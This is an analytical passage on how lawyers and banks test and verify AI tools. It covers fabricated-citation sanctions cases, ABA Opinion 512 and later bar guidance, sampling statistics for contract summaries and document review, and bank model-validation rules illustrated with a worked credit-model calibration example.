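A lawyer can look up a court decision that an AI tool cites. If the decision exists and supports the argument, the tool's error rate hardly matters for that citation. A doctor has no equally quick way to check a sepsis score. Rules for lawyers have therefore concentrated on reviewing outputs, and the best-known American guidance lets lawyers review less once they have tested a tool. So lawyers have to ask how much review they can skip after testing, as well as whether review can replace testing, which was the question for the police and hospitals.

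### Invented cases in New York and London

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had treated the chatbot as a kind of search engine. When he asked it whether one of the cases was real, it answered that it was. He was relying on the tool to check its own output, when a search in any legal database would have shown that the case didn't exist.

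The High Court in London dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde* (2025). In one, a barrister had cited five decisions that did not exist, although she denied using AI. In the other, 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had found them with the help of AI, and his solicitor had not checked them. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and said that anyone who researches with AI must check the results against authoritative sources. They also judged the tools themselves, saying that freely available chatbots cannot do reliable legal research.

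All these lawyers failed to check the AI's output, but some AI users go wrong earlier, by not learning about the tool before they use it. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the first wave of sanctions cases repeatedly said they had not known that AI could fabricate information, or had thought the tool was equivalent to a legal database such as Westlaw. If they had read a little about ChatGPT beforehand, they would have known what to look for in its answers.

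### What Opinion 512 expects before use

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. Its ethics committee wrote the opinion to interpret the ABA's model rules of conduct, which states adapt into their own rules. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes that the opinion does not bind lawyers. It has still been influential, and at least one state bar has copied part of it word for word.

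Under the opinion, competent lawyers need a "reasonable understanding" of what the particular tool they use can and cannot do. They don't have to be experts, and they may rely on someone else who knows the tool. The committee suggests reading about legal AI products and attending courses, and expects lawyers to keep their knowledge current. A lawyer could do all of this without running a test or seeing an error rate. Bank supervisors, by contrast, expect banks to validate even the models they buy.

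The committee warns that a tool may give unreliable, incomplete or discriminatory results if its training data are limited, outdated or biased. It does not tell lawyers to ask the provider for details about the data, or say what to do if the provider refuses. Outdated data may be the easiest of these problems for a lawyer to test for, by asking the tool about recent changes in a field they know well. A model trained on texts written before a statute changed may state the old law as if it were current.

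A lawyer must independently verify the tool's output, and the appropriate degree of verification depends on the tool and the task. The committee describes two situations in which less verification may be enough.

The first is a contract review. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts may not have to read them all. The lawyer must first have read a smaller subset, compared those contracts with their summaries and found the summaries accurate. This test is a pre-use assessment, and it amounts to local validation if the subset comes from the contracts in question.

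The second passage concerns tools made for legal practice or for a discrete legal task, "such as generating ideas". These may require less verification, particularly if the lawyer's prior experience with the tool gives "a reasonable basis for relying on its results". The passage does not require a test, so a lawyer who has used a product for a year and remembers no mistakes could claim to satisfy it.

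### The criticism of May 2026

National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects to both passages. The Mississippi Bar had copied the sentence on prior experience into its Opinion 267 and told lawyers to "trust but verify". The article argues that lawyers should instead treat every output as unverified until they have confirmed it.

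Its main objection is that providers update models, interfaces and safeguards, so a lawyer's experience last week may not predict how the tool behaves today. Elsewhere in the opinion, the committee calls generative AI "a rapidly moving target", which is hard to reconcile with relying on past experience. Noting the version number may not help, because, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out, performance is often unstable even within a named version.

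The National Law Review article also considers the contract example incomplete, because the committee did not mention how much is at stake, how much harm a missed provision could cause or whether the subset has to be representative. The article would still accept a subset test as support for limited triage or a first pass, as long as the test is recent and uses the same tool, workflow and set of documents as the real review.

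Finally, the opinion cites a Stanford study in which legal research tools "hallucinate between 17% and 33% of the time". That finding weakens the argument that tools made for lawyers need less checking.

The opinion is easier to defend when read in full. Its section on candour requires lawyers to review AI output, including citations, and correct any errors before they submit it to a court, with no exception for familiar products. The article imagines a lawyer who files fake citations because a legal research tool has always worked well, but that lawyer would be breaching the opinion. The committee's own example of a discrete task, asking for ten ideas for a cross-examination, is also fairly harmless. The lawyer will judge each idea on its merits, so it makes little difference how many bad ones the tool usually produces.

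This defence doesn't cover advice that never reaches a court. If a client asks whether a former employee may join a competitor, the lawyer may answer by email, and no judge or opponent will look up the cases in it. The sentence on prior experience could justify a lighter check there, but such experience is a poor basis for one because lawyers mostly notice the mistakes they check for. A lawyer who has asked a tool 200 questions but looked up only 20 of the answers has a sample of 20, and even if all 20 were right, the true error rate could still be about 14%.

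### How often legal research tools are wrong

The Stanford study, by Magesh and colleagues, first appeared in 2024 as *Hallucination-Free?*. It used about 200 questions to test research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that find documents in a legal database and write answers from them. An answer counted as a hallucination if it got the law or the facts wrong, or cited a source that did not support it. Two of the products hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and a third on about 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

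These products are now old, and some of the questions were deliberately misleading. One asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, when she had joined the majority. The rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary research in 2026. The researchers' definition of an error is still useful because it includes citing real cases that do not support the point. A lawyer who only confirms that each case exists will miss those errors.

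Even a small test will also usually reveal a high error rate. If a tool is wrong 17% of the time, a lawyer who thoroughly checks 20 answers will find at least one mistake about 98% of the time. The Stanford figures are therefore a good argument against relying on vague experience, but not against the kind of test in the contract example.

A newer study, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), tested models on Indian law. Leading models did well on established contract principles and older case law, but badly where legislation had changed, for example after the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act, which deals with when courts order people to perform their contracts. The rate of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7%.

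That figure is a peak rather than an average, and it may not apply in other countries. The pattern matters more than the figure, because a lawyer who mostly asks about settled law will have good experiences with a tool, and those experiences will be least useful as a guide when a question concerns a new statute. How confident the answers sound won't give the lawyer much warning either.

The same study surveyed 380 law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often than those who had not. People seem to learn to verify partly from bad experiences, which can have serious consequences for a practising lawyer.

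Some lawyers have tested generative tools and decided against them. The New Jersey public defender's office explored whether language models could help with daily work. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that the models handled nuanced legal contexts poorly and gave incomplete, wordy or irrelevant answers. The paper calls such failure rates unacceptable in work where a false citation can affect the outcome of a case. It instead studies *retrieval*, in which software searches existing documents and so may miss a relevant decision but does not invent one.

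### What fifty contracts can show

Suppose a client is buying a company that has 1,050 contracts. The lawyer picks 50 at random, reads them, compares them with the tool's summaries and finds no errors. Under Opinion 512, the lawyer may not have to read the other 1,000.

The remaining summaries may still contain errors, even after this test. If 6% of the tool's summaries were faulty, the chance of drawing 50 good ones in a row would be 0.94 to the 50th power, or about 4.5%. By the usual 95% standard, 6% is therefore roughly the highest error rate consistent with the test. A shortcut called the *rule of three* puts this upper limit at about 3 divided by *n* after *n* checks with no errors.

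| Summaries checked, all accurate | Highest plausible error rate | Faulty summaries in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | up to 60 |
| 150 | 2% | up to 20 |
| 300 | 1% | up to 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1 |

There may be no faulty summaries, but the lawyer cannot know that from 50 contracts. The committee did not set a minimum sample, so three accurate summaries would arguably fit its wording, even though the true error rate could still be as high as 63%.

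The harm from 60 faulty summaries would depend on the faults. A wrong address for notices is a nuisance, but a missed change-of-control clause, which may let the other party end the contract when the company changes hands, could lose the buyer a major customer. If 2% of the contracts contain such a clause, a sample of 50 will contain about one on average, with a 36% chance of containing none.

A tool that always overlooks this clause will still pass the test 36% of the time, and the lawyer will then miss all of the roughly 20 clauses in the other 1,000 contracts. A tool that overlooks half of these clauses will pass about 60% of the time. Reading the 50 contracts more carefully does not change these odds, because the sample contains too few examples of the clause.

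A better test would add contracts that the firm already knows contain the clause, perhaps from earlier deals. If the tool finds the clause in all of 30 such contracts, its sensitivity for that clause is probably at least 90%. The lawyer still needs the random sample to estimate ordinary errors, and it may also reveal unexpected problems. The critics are right to ask for a representative sample, but even a perfectly representative sample of 50 usually provides little evidence about how well the tool finds a rare clause.

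### The older practice of testing document-review software

Litigators have faced a similar problem for years. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, which may mean searching millions of emails. Since 2012, courts have allowed lawyers to use software that learns from examples and predicts which documents are relevant. Lawyers judge this software by its *recall* (also called sensitivity), the share of relevant documents that it finds.

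Lawyers can badly misjudge what share of the relevant documents their software has found if they look only at its results. In a 1985 study, Blair and Maron observed lawyers defending a lawsuit over a train accident as they searched about 40,000 documents by keyword. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but the researchers sampled the rest of the collection and estimated that they had found about 20%.

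Litigators therefore also sample the documents the software rejected. Suppose it selects 10,000 of 100,000 documents, and reviewers confirm that 8,000 are relevant. The lawyers then read a random sample of 2,000 of the 90,000 rejected documents and find that 40, or 2%, are relevant. This suggests that the software missed about 1,800 relevant documents, so its recall is 8,000 out of 9,800, or 82%. With a sample of that size, the true figure is probably between about 77% and 86%.

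Courts have sometimes approved detailed procedures for testing document-review software. A 2018 order in an American price-fixing case about chickens called for a sample of about 3,000 documents, including 2,000 that the software had excluded. An expert would read them without knowing how they had been classified. The order described recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, and applied the same procedure to reviews that people did without the software.

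The practice has carried over to newer tools. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes lawyers drawing separate samples from different categories of AI output before they decide what to hand over. This combines the two kinds of check, because the lawyers review individual outputs to measure the error rate of the whole process before they rely on it.

Contract lawyers could do the same, which would answer much of the criticism of Opinion 512. The committee describes a lawyer who tested the tool beforehand. If the lawyer instead ran the tool on all 1,050 contracts and then checked a sample of the summaries, it would not matter if the provider later changed the model, because the sample would come from the work the lawyer will use. The standard would have to be higher than in litigation, however. A court may accept that a party missed a fifth of the relevant emails after a reasonable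 search, but a buyer would be less likely to accept that its lawyer missed a fifth of the change-of-control clauses.

### New York's certification rule

New York's state courts chose to make lawyers check AI output. Under Part 161 of the courts' rules, in force since 1 June 2026, lawyers may use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it, according to LexBlog (2026). They must independently verify that a filing contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other false information. According to Mondaq's description of the proposal, a lawyer's signature certifies that the paper contains no fictitious AI-generated content, and the court can impose sanctions if it does. The committee behind the proposal said this was not a new duty, since lawyers already had to review papers before filing them.

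A lawyer whose brief cites an invented case cannot defend it by saying that the tool did well in tests. In *LeTennier*, a recent New York appeal, a lawyer filed 23 fake citations, many of them after learning of the problem. The lawyer told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate, but this did not persuade the judges, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

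A strict rule makes sense for citations. Suppose a tool invents one in 1,000. A lawyer who files 50 briefs a year with 30 citations each would have a 78% chance of filing at least one fake that year. To show that the rate was that low, the lawyer would need to check about 3,000 citations without finding an error, twice as many as they file in a year. Looking up each citation they file is easier and catches the fakes.

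A lawyer who reviews everything in an AI-generated draft still has to decide how to divide the time. The lawyer has to check that each case exists, that quotations are exact, that the draft doesn't overstate what a case decided and that the reasoning holds up. Part 161 includes a model rule that requires careful review where individual judges choose to adopt it. *From Process to Evidence* argues that certifying such a review shows that it took place, not that it was effective. Testing a tool doesn't excuse a lawyer from checking its output, but it can show where the tool tends to fail. Without that evidence, the lawyer can only guess which parts of a draft need the most attention.

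The courts followed the rule with a guide for attorneys in October. The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) reports that lawyers must verify every citation and record that they did so. A firm that also recorded which citations failed would gradually learn its tool's error rate on the firm's own work, with almost no extra work.

### Guidance from three state bars

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved by its House of Delegates on 31 October, address the tool and its output separately. Guideline 1B covers "Bias, Reliability, and Consequential Uses", and Guideline 3A covers diligence and the verification of AI-assisted work. The guidelines do not amend New York's rules of professional conduct, as Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* notes, but they show firms how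 the bar's leaders expect existing duties to apply.

The New York State Bar's advice on fees may affect how much firms test AI tools. According to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*, lawyers should not charge clients for the time AI saved or for time spent learning a new tool. They may charge for checking its work. This is fair to clients, who should not pay for a lawyer's general education, but it gives firms a reason to prefer checking answers to testing the tool. A test on a client's own contracts could arguably count as work on that client's matter.

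The State Bar of California's revised *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is clearer than Opinion 512 about the order of a lawyer's duties. It describes two duties of competence. Lawyers must develop a reasonable understanding of a system's capabilities, data sources, limitations and risks "before deploying it", and must then use their own judgement to review, verify and correct its output. They must also reassess the system when they use it for a new kind of task, and periodically because updates may change it.

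Lawyers remain responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, and the State Bar of California does not say that a successful test allows less verification. It also gives no advice on sampling or error rates. It warns lawyers not to rely on a provider's generalised marketing assurances about confidentiality, and it would have been sensible to give the same warning about accuracy.

California's Supreme Court had asked for the guidance to cover AI agents. Before deploying one, a lawyer must understand when it may act without prompting, which data it can reach and which safeguards would prevent errors. The agent must not file documents or communicate with a court by itself. Florida may go further. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports on a proposed opinion that agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else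 that calls for a lawyer's judgement. Testing an agent would not lift this restriction, because the objection is to delegating the judgement at all.

### Negligence in English law

A client who loses money because of a lawyer's AI tool may also sue. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, released one on AI harms on 7 July 2026 (4 Pump Court, *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). The statement explains how judges could apply existing law to AI, but it does not bind courts, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes.

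The taskforce regards AI as a tool for which its user remains liable. According to a summary by another firm, Burges Salmon, a professional may be negligent for using an unsuitable model, failing to do proper due diligence, or failing to test or validate AI outputs effectively.

In practice, failing to test a tool and failing to check its answers will often matter together, because a client has to show that the lawyer's carelessness caused a loss. A solicitor who never tested a tool but read every contract it summarized probably harmed nobody by not testing it. A solicitor who relied on untested summaries and missed a clause would find the lack of testing much harder to defend. A record of a few hundred checked summaries would be good evidence of reasonable care, even if an error got through.

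Avoiding AI may not always be safe, since a professional could be liable for not using it where a competent colleague would have, according to Burges Salmon. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that the taskforce thinks the strict liability regime for defective products is unlikely to cover most professional AI tools, so clients will also find it difficult to hold the provider liable without showing fault.

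### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, concludes in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that the net value of generative AI to lawyers will often be negligible. He defines that value as the time saved minus the cost of verification. Models can produce text with no basis in reality, and nobody can fully see how they arrived at it. Lawyers owe strict duties to courts and clients, so the more work they give to AI, the more they have to check by hand.

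Others have made parts of the same argument before and since. *Caveat Lector* (2024) advised lawyers to weigh the resources needed to verify a text against those needed to write it the traditional way. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* describes verification as becoming the most time-consuming part of AI-assisted legal work, while clients resist paying hourly rates for machine-drafted text.

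One reply is that checking an answer can take far less time than finding it. A lawyer might need a day to find a decision on an unusual point but only 20 minutes to read it. Yuvaraj's argument is weak for tasks like this but much stronger for summaries, because fully verifying a contract summary means reading the contract, which the lawyer wanted to avoid.

Sampling can help with summaries. If each of the 1,050 contracts takes half an hour to read, checking every summary takes 525 hours and the tool saves no time. Checking 300 takes 150 hours, and if the lawyer finds no errors, there are probably no more than about eight faulty summaries among the other 750. Checking only 50 takes 25 hours, but even if the lawyer finds no errors, about 60 of the rest could be faulty. The client may reasonably accept either risk in exchange for a lower bill, provided the lawyer explains it. *From Process to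 Evidence* argues that lawyers who cannot run a test have no basis for verifying less, and must either verify everything or accept a significant risk.

Software might also do some of the checking. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* names several products that check drafts for accurate citations and consistent logic. A program can easily confirm that a case exists, but judging whether the case supports the argument is harder. Lexis+ AI, one of the products named, had a 17% hallucination rate in the Stanford study, so a lawyer would have to assess the checker as well.

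Yuvaraj's argument also assumes that lawyers will do all the verification they should. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) explains that lawyers still check briefs because the risks of sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputation outweigh the effort of checking. That explanation fits court papers, where an opponent has a strong reason to look up the citations. A contract summary has no opponent to check it, and a mistake in one may go unnoticed for years. Lawyers therefore have the least incentive to verify this kind of work, which also takes the longest to verify.

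Small firms find this hardest. Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, finds the bar associations' advice generally sound but says it assumes resources that most practices lack. A large firm can have a committee evaluate a tool, while a sole practitioner has to do it alone. Sampling also saves less work on small jobs. If a lawyer checks the summaries of 30 out of 40 contracts and finds no errors, one or two of the remaining ten could still be faulty, so the lawyer might as well check those too.

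## Banks: independent validation of models before they are used

Bank supervisors expect a large bank to have its models tested by people who did not build them and have no stake in whether they pass. Supervisors call this *model validation*, and the expectation is older than the other duties to test AI tools. An American supervisor issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on validation in 2000.

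Banks also have a financial reason to test their models, because they lose money if they underestimate how many borrowers will default. A facial recognition error, by contrast, harms the person wrongly identified.

### The 2011 guidance

The starting text is *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in 2011. It defines a *model* as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A credit score fits this definition even if it isn't described as AI. The supervisors saw two main sources of risk, which were that a model may be wrong and that a bank may misuse a sound one. For example, a bank might apply an accurate model of mortgage defaults to credit cards, where it may do badly.

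One of the three core elements of validation is checking a model's *conceptual soundness*, which means examining its design and the evidence for its methods and variables. For example, if a model treats ten years at one address as a sign that a borrower is low-risk, a validator should ask what evidence supports this and whether it holds for young borrowers, who have rarely lived anywhere that long.

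Developers should rigorously assess the quality and relevance of their data, and validation has to cover a model's inputs as well as its calculations. The supervisors warned that estimates can become too optimistic in good times, when the data may not reflect harder conditions. Loan data from a boom, for example, include few borrowers who lost their jobs.

*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's estimates with what happened. *Back-testing* does this for a period that the developers did not use to build the model. For example, validators can take loans from an earlier year, give the model only what the bank knew then, and compare its estimates with how many borrowers defaulted. Because the outcomes are already known, the bank can do this before it relies on the model.

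After a model goes into use, *ongoing monitoring* checks whether changes in products, customers or markets have made it less accurate. It examines the results of thousands of loans together, unlike output review, in which a loan officer looks at one application. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review each model at least once a year.

Validation rests on the principle of *effective challenge*, which the Federal Reserve defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus rises with the volume of lending, and has no influence if nobody answers their reports, however well they understand the model. Developers may run some of the tests themselves if an independent party reviews their work critically and adds to it where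 necessary.

A bank's validators need enough influence to stop a model from being put into use, whereas overseers under the EU's AI Act need authority mainly over a system already in use.

### When the vendor keeps its model secret

The 2011 guidance applied equally to models a bank built and models it bought. If a bank could not run an important test, perhaps for lack of data, it was to pay more attention to the model's limitations and tell senior managers about them. The managers could then adjust the model's estimates, restrict its use or rely on other models as well.

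American supervisors replaced this guidance in 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology, but the same principles still apply. The bank or an outside party should validate the model, and the bank should understand its design, the data behind it and how well it performs. The Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Bridges*, where NEC's wish for confidentiality did not relieve the police of their duty.

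Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects a bank to satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standards (*Model risk management principles for banks*, SS1/23, 2023). The bank should also verify that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, validate its own use of the model, and monitor the results on its own customers. These checks require detailed documentation from the vendor, so a bank should ask for it before signing the contract.

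Validators can learn a lot without seeing the code. They can change one input at a time and see how the score changes, or compare the scores with those from a simple model the bank built itself. The most informative test is usually to run the product on the bank's own past loans.

### Testing a purchased credit model

Suppose a bank buys a model that estimates each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The vendor reports an AUC of 74%, which measures how well the model ranks defaulters above other borrowers. The bank's validators run the model on 10,000 old loans and divide the loans into five equal bands by score.

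| Score band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (safest) | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 18 | 0.9% |
| B | 2,000 | 1.0% | 20 | 41 | 2.1% |
| C | 2,000 | 2.0% | 40 | 77 | 3.9% |
| D | 2,000 | 4.0% | 80 | 152 | 7.6% |
| E (riskiest) | 2,000 | 8.0% | 160 | 312 | 15.6% |
| All | 10,000 | 3.1% | 310 | 600 | 6.0% |

The model ranks borrowers well. The actual default rate rises from each band to the next, and the AUC calculated from these bands is about 75%, slightly better than the vendor's figure. But nearly twice as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted. The AUC does not measure this error because it depends only on the order of the scores, and would stay the same if the vendor halved every prediction.

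Statisticians call the ability to rank cases *discrimination*, which is unrelated to the legal term. They call the match between predicted and actual rates *calibration*. This model discriminates well but is badly calibrated.

The vendor may have been honest. If it built the model on customers with steadier incomes than this bank's and tested it on others from the same group, its predictions would have fitted the test customers well. In slides for its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the PRA warned that this kind of test may not expose the problem, because the training and test data come from the same unrepresentative sample.

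If the bank loses £6,000 on each default, it would expect to lose £1.86 million on these loans but would actually lose £3.6 million. Suppose it also earns £300 on each loan after its other costs, so that Band D brings in £600,000. The model predicts losses of £480,000 in that band, which would leave a profit of £120,000, but the actual losses are £912,000, so the bank loses £312,000.

Whether the bank can still use the model depends on the purpose. The PRA gives accuracy as an example of a design objective for pricing models, and discriminatory power as one for rating systems. This model ranks applicants well, which is enough for a bank that only wants to turn away the riskiest fifth. But if a bank uses the predictions to set interest rates or decide how much money to put aside for losses, the predicted rates need to be accurate.

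A loan officer who reviewed every application would probably not notice the fault, because each borrower either repays or defaults, and neither outcome shows whether the risk was 4% or 7.6%. The model's 4% rate implies two defaults among 50 loans in band D. At the true rate of 7.6%, the officer would still see two or fewer about a quarter of the time. Officers can catch other errors that a test on old loans would not prevent, such as a forged payslip or a mistyped salary.

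The bank could correct the model by multiplying each prediction by 600/310, or about 1.94, which raises the figure for band D to 7.7%. It should then check the corrected model on loans from other years. Borrowers tend to default together when the economy turns down, so 10,000 loans from a single year are weaker evidence than they would be if borrowers defaulted independently. For this reason, the PRA expects tests to cover a variety of economic conditions.

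The table also leaves out everyone the bank refused. If the bank approved some of them using the new model, they might default more often than earlier borrowers with the same scores.

Real models go out of date in much the same way. Bailey's letter *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL* (2025) gave British lenders the PRA's findings from auditors' reports on how lenders estimate future credit losses. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA issues Dear CFO letter on IFRS 9 expected credit losses* (2025), the PRA found that the factors now driving credit risk differ from those that existing models were built to capture.

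### What changed in America in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the new guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring and a handbook that OCC examiners had used.

The core elements remain, including effective challenge. The supervisors now state that validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use". A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if the bank gives more attention to the model's limitations, tells the relevant people about them and applies suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Monitoring can therefore temporarily replace validation, but only as an exception that the bank has to justify.

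In other respects the new guidance is much weaker. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They no longer call for a review at least once a year, and the timing now depends on the model and how the bank uses it. They also limit model risk to the potential for adverse financial consequences, which the 2011 definition did not do. A model that turns away good borrowers from one ethnic group might cost the bank little, so a bank that looked only for financial risk could overlook the problem, although laws against discrimination in lending still apply.

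The largest change may be in how examiners can use the guidance. In 2011, supervisors told all banks to make their policies consistent with it. Now non-compliance alone "will not result in supervisory criticism", though supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit model has to explain why that was unsafe rather than simply cite the guidance.

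Smaller banks may still face questions about AI from state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI, so a bank should validate a machine-learning model that predicts defaults, but the guidance does not apply to a language model that drafts the report a loan committee relies on. Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for such tools under their general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this approach for leaving bankers to work out many of the problems themselves. The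 CBA (2025), a trade group for consumer banks, had asked regulators to explain how the existing principles apply to AI, and had opposed a comprehensive overhaul.

The exclusion does not mean that banks may ignore the risks, as Stanley argued in June in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026). That month, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. Harker wrote in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

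On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The framework creates no requirements for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some principles of model risk management may still be useful for these systems, but that banks may adapt how often and how much they test, and how independent the testers are.

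The framework is unclear about whether human review is needed in addition to testing or can replace some of it. The OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may need both more direct human oversight and more independent validation. But it also lets banks classify a use's risk partly by how much human oversight it has. A bank could assign someone to approve an AI tool's credit reports, put the tool in a lower risk class, and then test it less. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a tool counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The American approach is reasonable only if the bank has evidence that the person approving the reports catches the tool's errors.

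### The British principles

SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its expectations are not binding, but they are firmer than the American ones. Banks should have every model independently reviewed. The intensity of the review depends on the model's *tier*, which the bank assigns based on the model's importance and complexity. Validators and developers should report to different managers. A named senior manager is accountable for the whole arrangement.

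The PRA also defines a model more broadly, allowing for qualitative output, whereas both American texts refer to quantitative estimates. The PRA's definition leaves more room for language models, whose output is usually text.

British banks should also test the human judgement that corrects a model, whereas rules in the other professions mostly treat the human reviewer as the safeguard. If managers think a model underestimates losses and add 20% to its figures, they have to justify the adjustment, and someone independent should review it. Monitoring should include an analysis of cases in which staff overrode the model, so a bank that follows SS1/23 would find out whether the applicants its officers approved against the model's advice repaid their loans.

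The PRA (2025) met 21 firms in October 2025 to discuss AI and machine learning, and its slides report the findings of a review of their governance. Some firms' policies classed AI models as at least medium complexity, but their inventories listed AI models as low complexity. A lower tier normally means lighter validation. Firms also said that how often they monitored a model depended on its tier, but their policies generally set no numerical limits. The PRA thought current monitoring was too infrequent, and that even six months between checks might be too long for a model that recalibrates itself.

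The slides also raise doubts about the tools that banks use to explain a model's decisions. These tools estimate how much each input contributed, but they assume that the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of income, savings and house prices. In the PRA's example, some of the tools ranked a variable among the ten most important when its true rank was 46th. Such errors can also mislead people who review a model's outputs. A loan officer who is told that missed payments lowered an applicant's score may check the payments carefully when something else determined the score.

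### Language models

The credit model was easy to test because every loan had one outcome. There are many correct ways to summarize a customer's complaint, and a language model may produce a different summary each time. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks as racing to understand the risks of these multi-purpose models.

A bank that uses a model to summarize complaints can decide in advance what counts as an error, such as a wrong amount or an omitted allegation, and have people check a sample of summaries for those errors. Lawyers similarly compare a subset of contracts with the summaries of them. The bank can also run each complaint through the model several times to measure its consistency. The error rate applies only to summarizing complaints, though, and staff can easily start using the same model for another task. According to Morrison Foerster's summary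 of the OCC's framework, a bank may therefore record before deployment what a system is for, what it is not for, which data it can access and what it may do.

Vendors can also update a language model without telling the bank. The PRA expects banks to repeat their tests after a material change, including one that builds up gradually in a model that adapts by itself, and its slides recommend tracking small changes so that they do not add up unnoticed. To detect changes to a vendor's model, a bank could rerun a fixed set of test cases every week. With 300 cases, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 10% would be easy to notice, because errors would increase from six to about 30. A rise to 3% would mean about nine errors, which could easily be chance. The bank could also insist on a contract that requires advance notice of updates or a version that the vendor does not change.

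If a model suddenly gets worse, there may be little time to repair it. The PRA suggests that firms approve a fallback model in advance and set numerical triggers for a new validation. In extreme cases they may need a switch that turns the model off.

Unknown training data can also make back-testing unreliable. Suppose a bank asks a language model trained in 2026 to predict which companies defaulted in 2024. The model may do very well because its training data included news reports of the bankruptcies. It may also have seen published test questions during training. The bank therefore needs test cases from its own unpublished files or from after the model's training ended, and it may have to run the model alongside its existing process for some months before the outcomes are known. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) helps firms with trials through its AI Live Testing scheme. The FCA's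 *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on the scheme for examples of good and poor practice.

Instead of validating a model before use, a bank could have a person approve each output, known as a "human in the loop". Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, doubt the value of this approach and consider overall accountability more important. They have a point when volumes are high. If a bank produces 10,000 summaries a day and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes 500 hours a day, or more than 60 full-time staff. But an accountable executive would still need test results to know how often the summaries are wrong.

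### Does validation become paperwork?

Critics say that validation produces documents more than it improves models. The mismatched inventories support them, since those firms wrote a rule about AI models but didn't apply it. Firms also duplicate work. Grant Thornton's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* reports that most firms assess their stress-testing models and their capital models separately, often for different committees on different timetables. Bringing both kinds of model under SS1/23 is meant to end this duplication.

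QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* describes mixed views among firms. Several people at discussions with the authorities called SS1/23 a pragmatic enabler of responsible AI adoption, though firms may be reluctant to criticise rules written by their supervisor. Others suggested that current methods may not be sustainable as AI spreads. A team that takes six weeks to validate a model can validate only about eight a year, which would be too few if every department wanted its own AI tool.

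Some of the paperwork is useful, however. The PRA could spot the mismatch only because firms had to keep inventories, and a hospital or police force without a list of its AI tools would have nothing to compare with its policy. The credit example also supports validation, because a few days' work on old loans found an error worth £1.74 million that reviews of individual applications would probably have missed.

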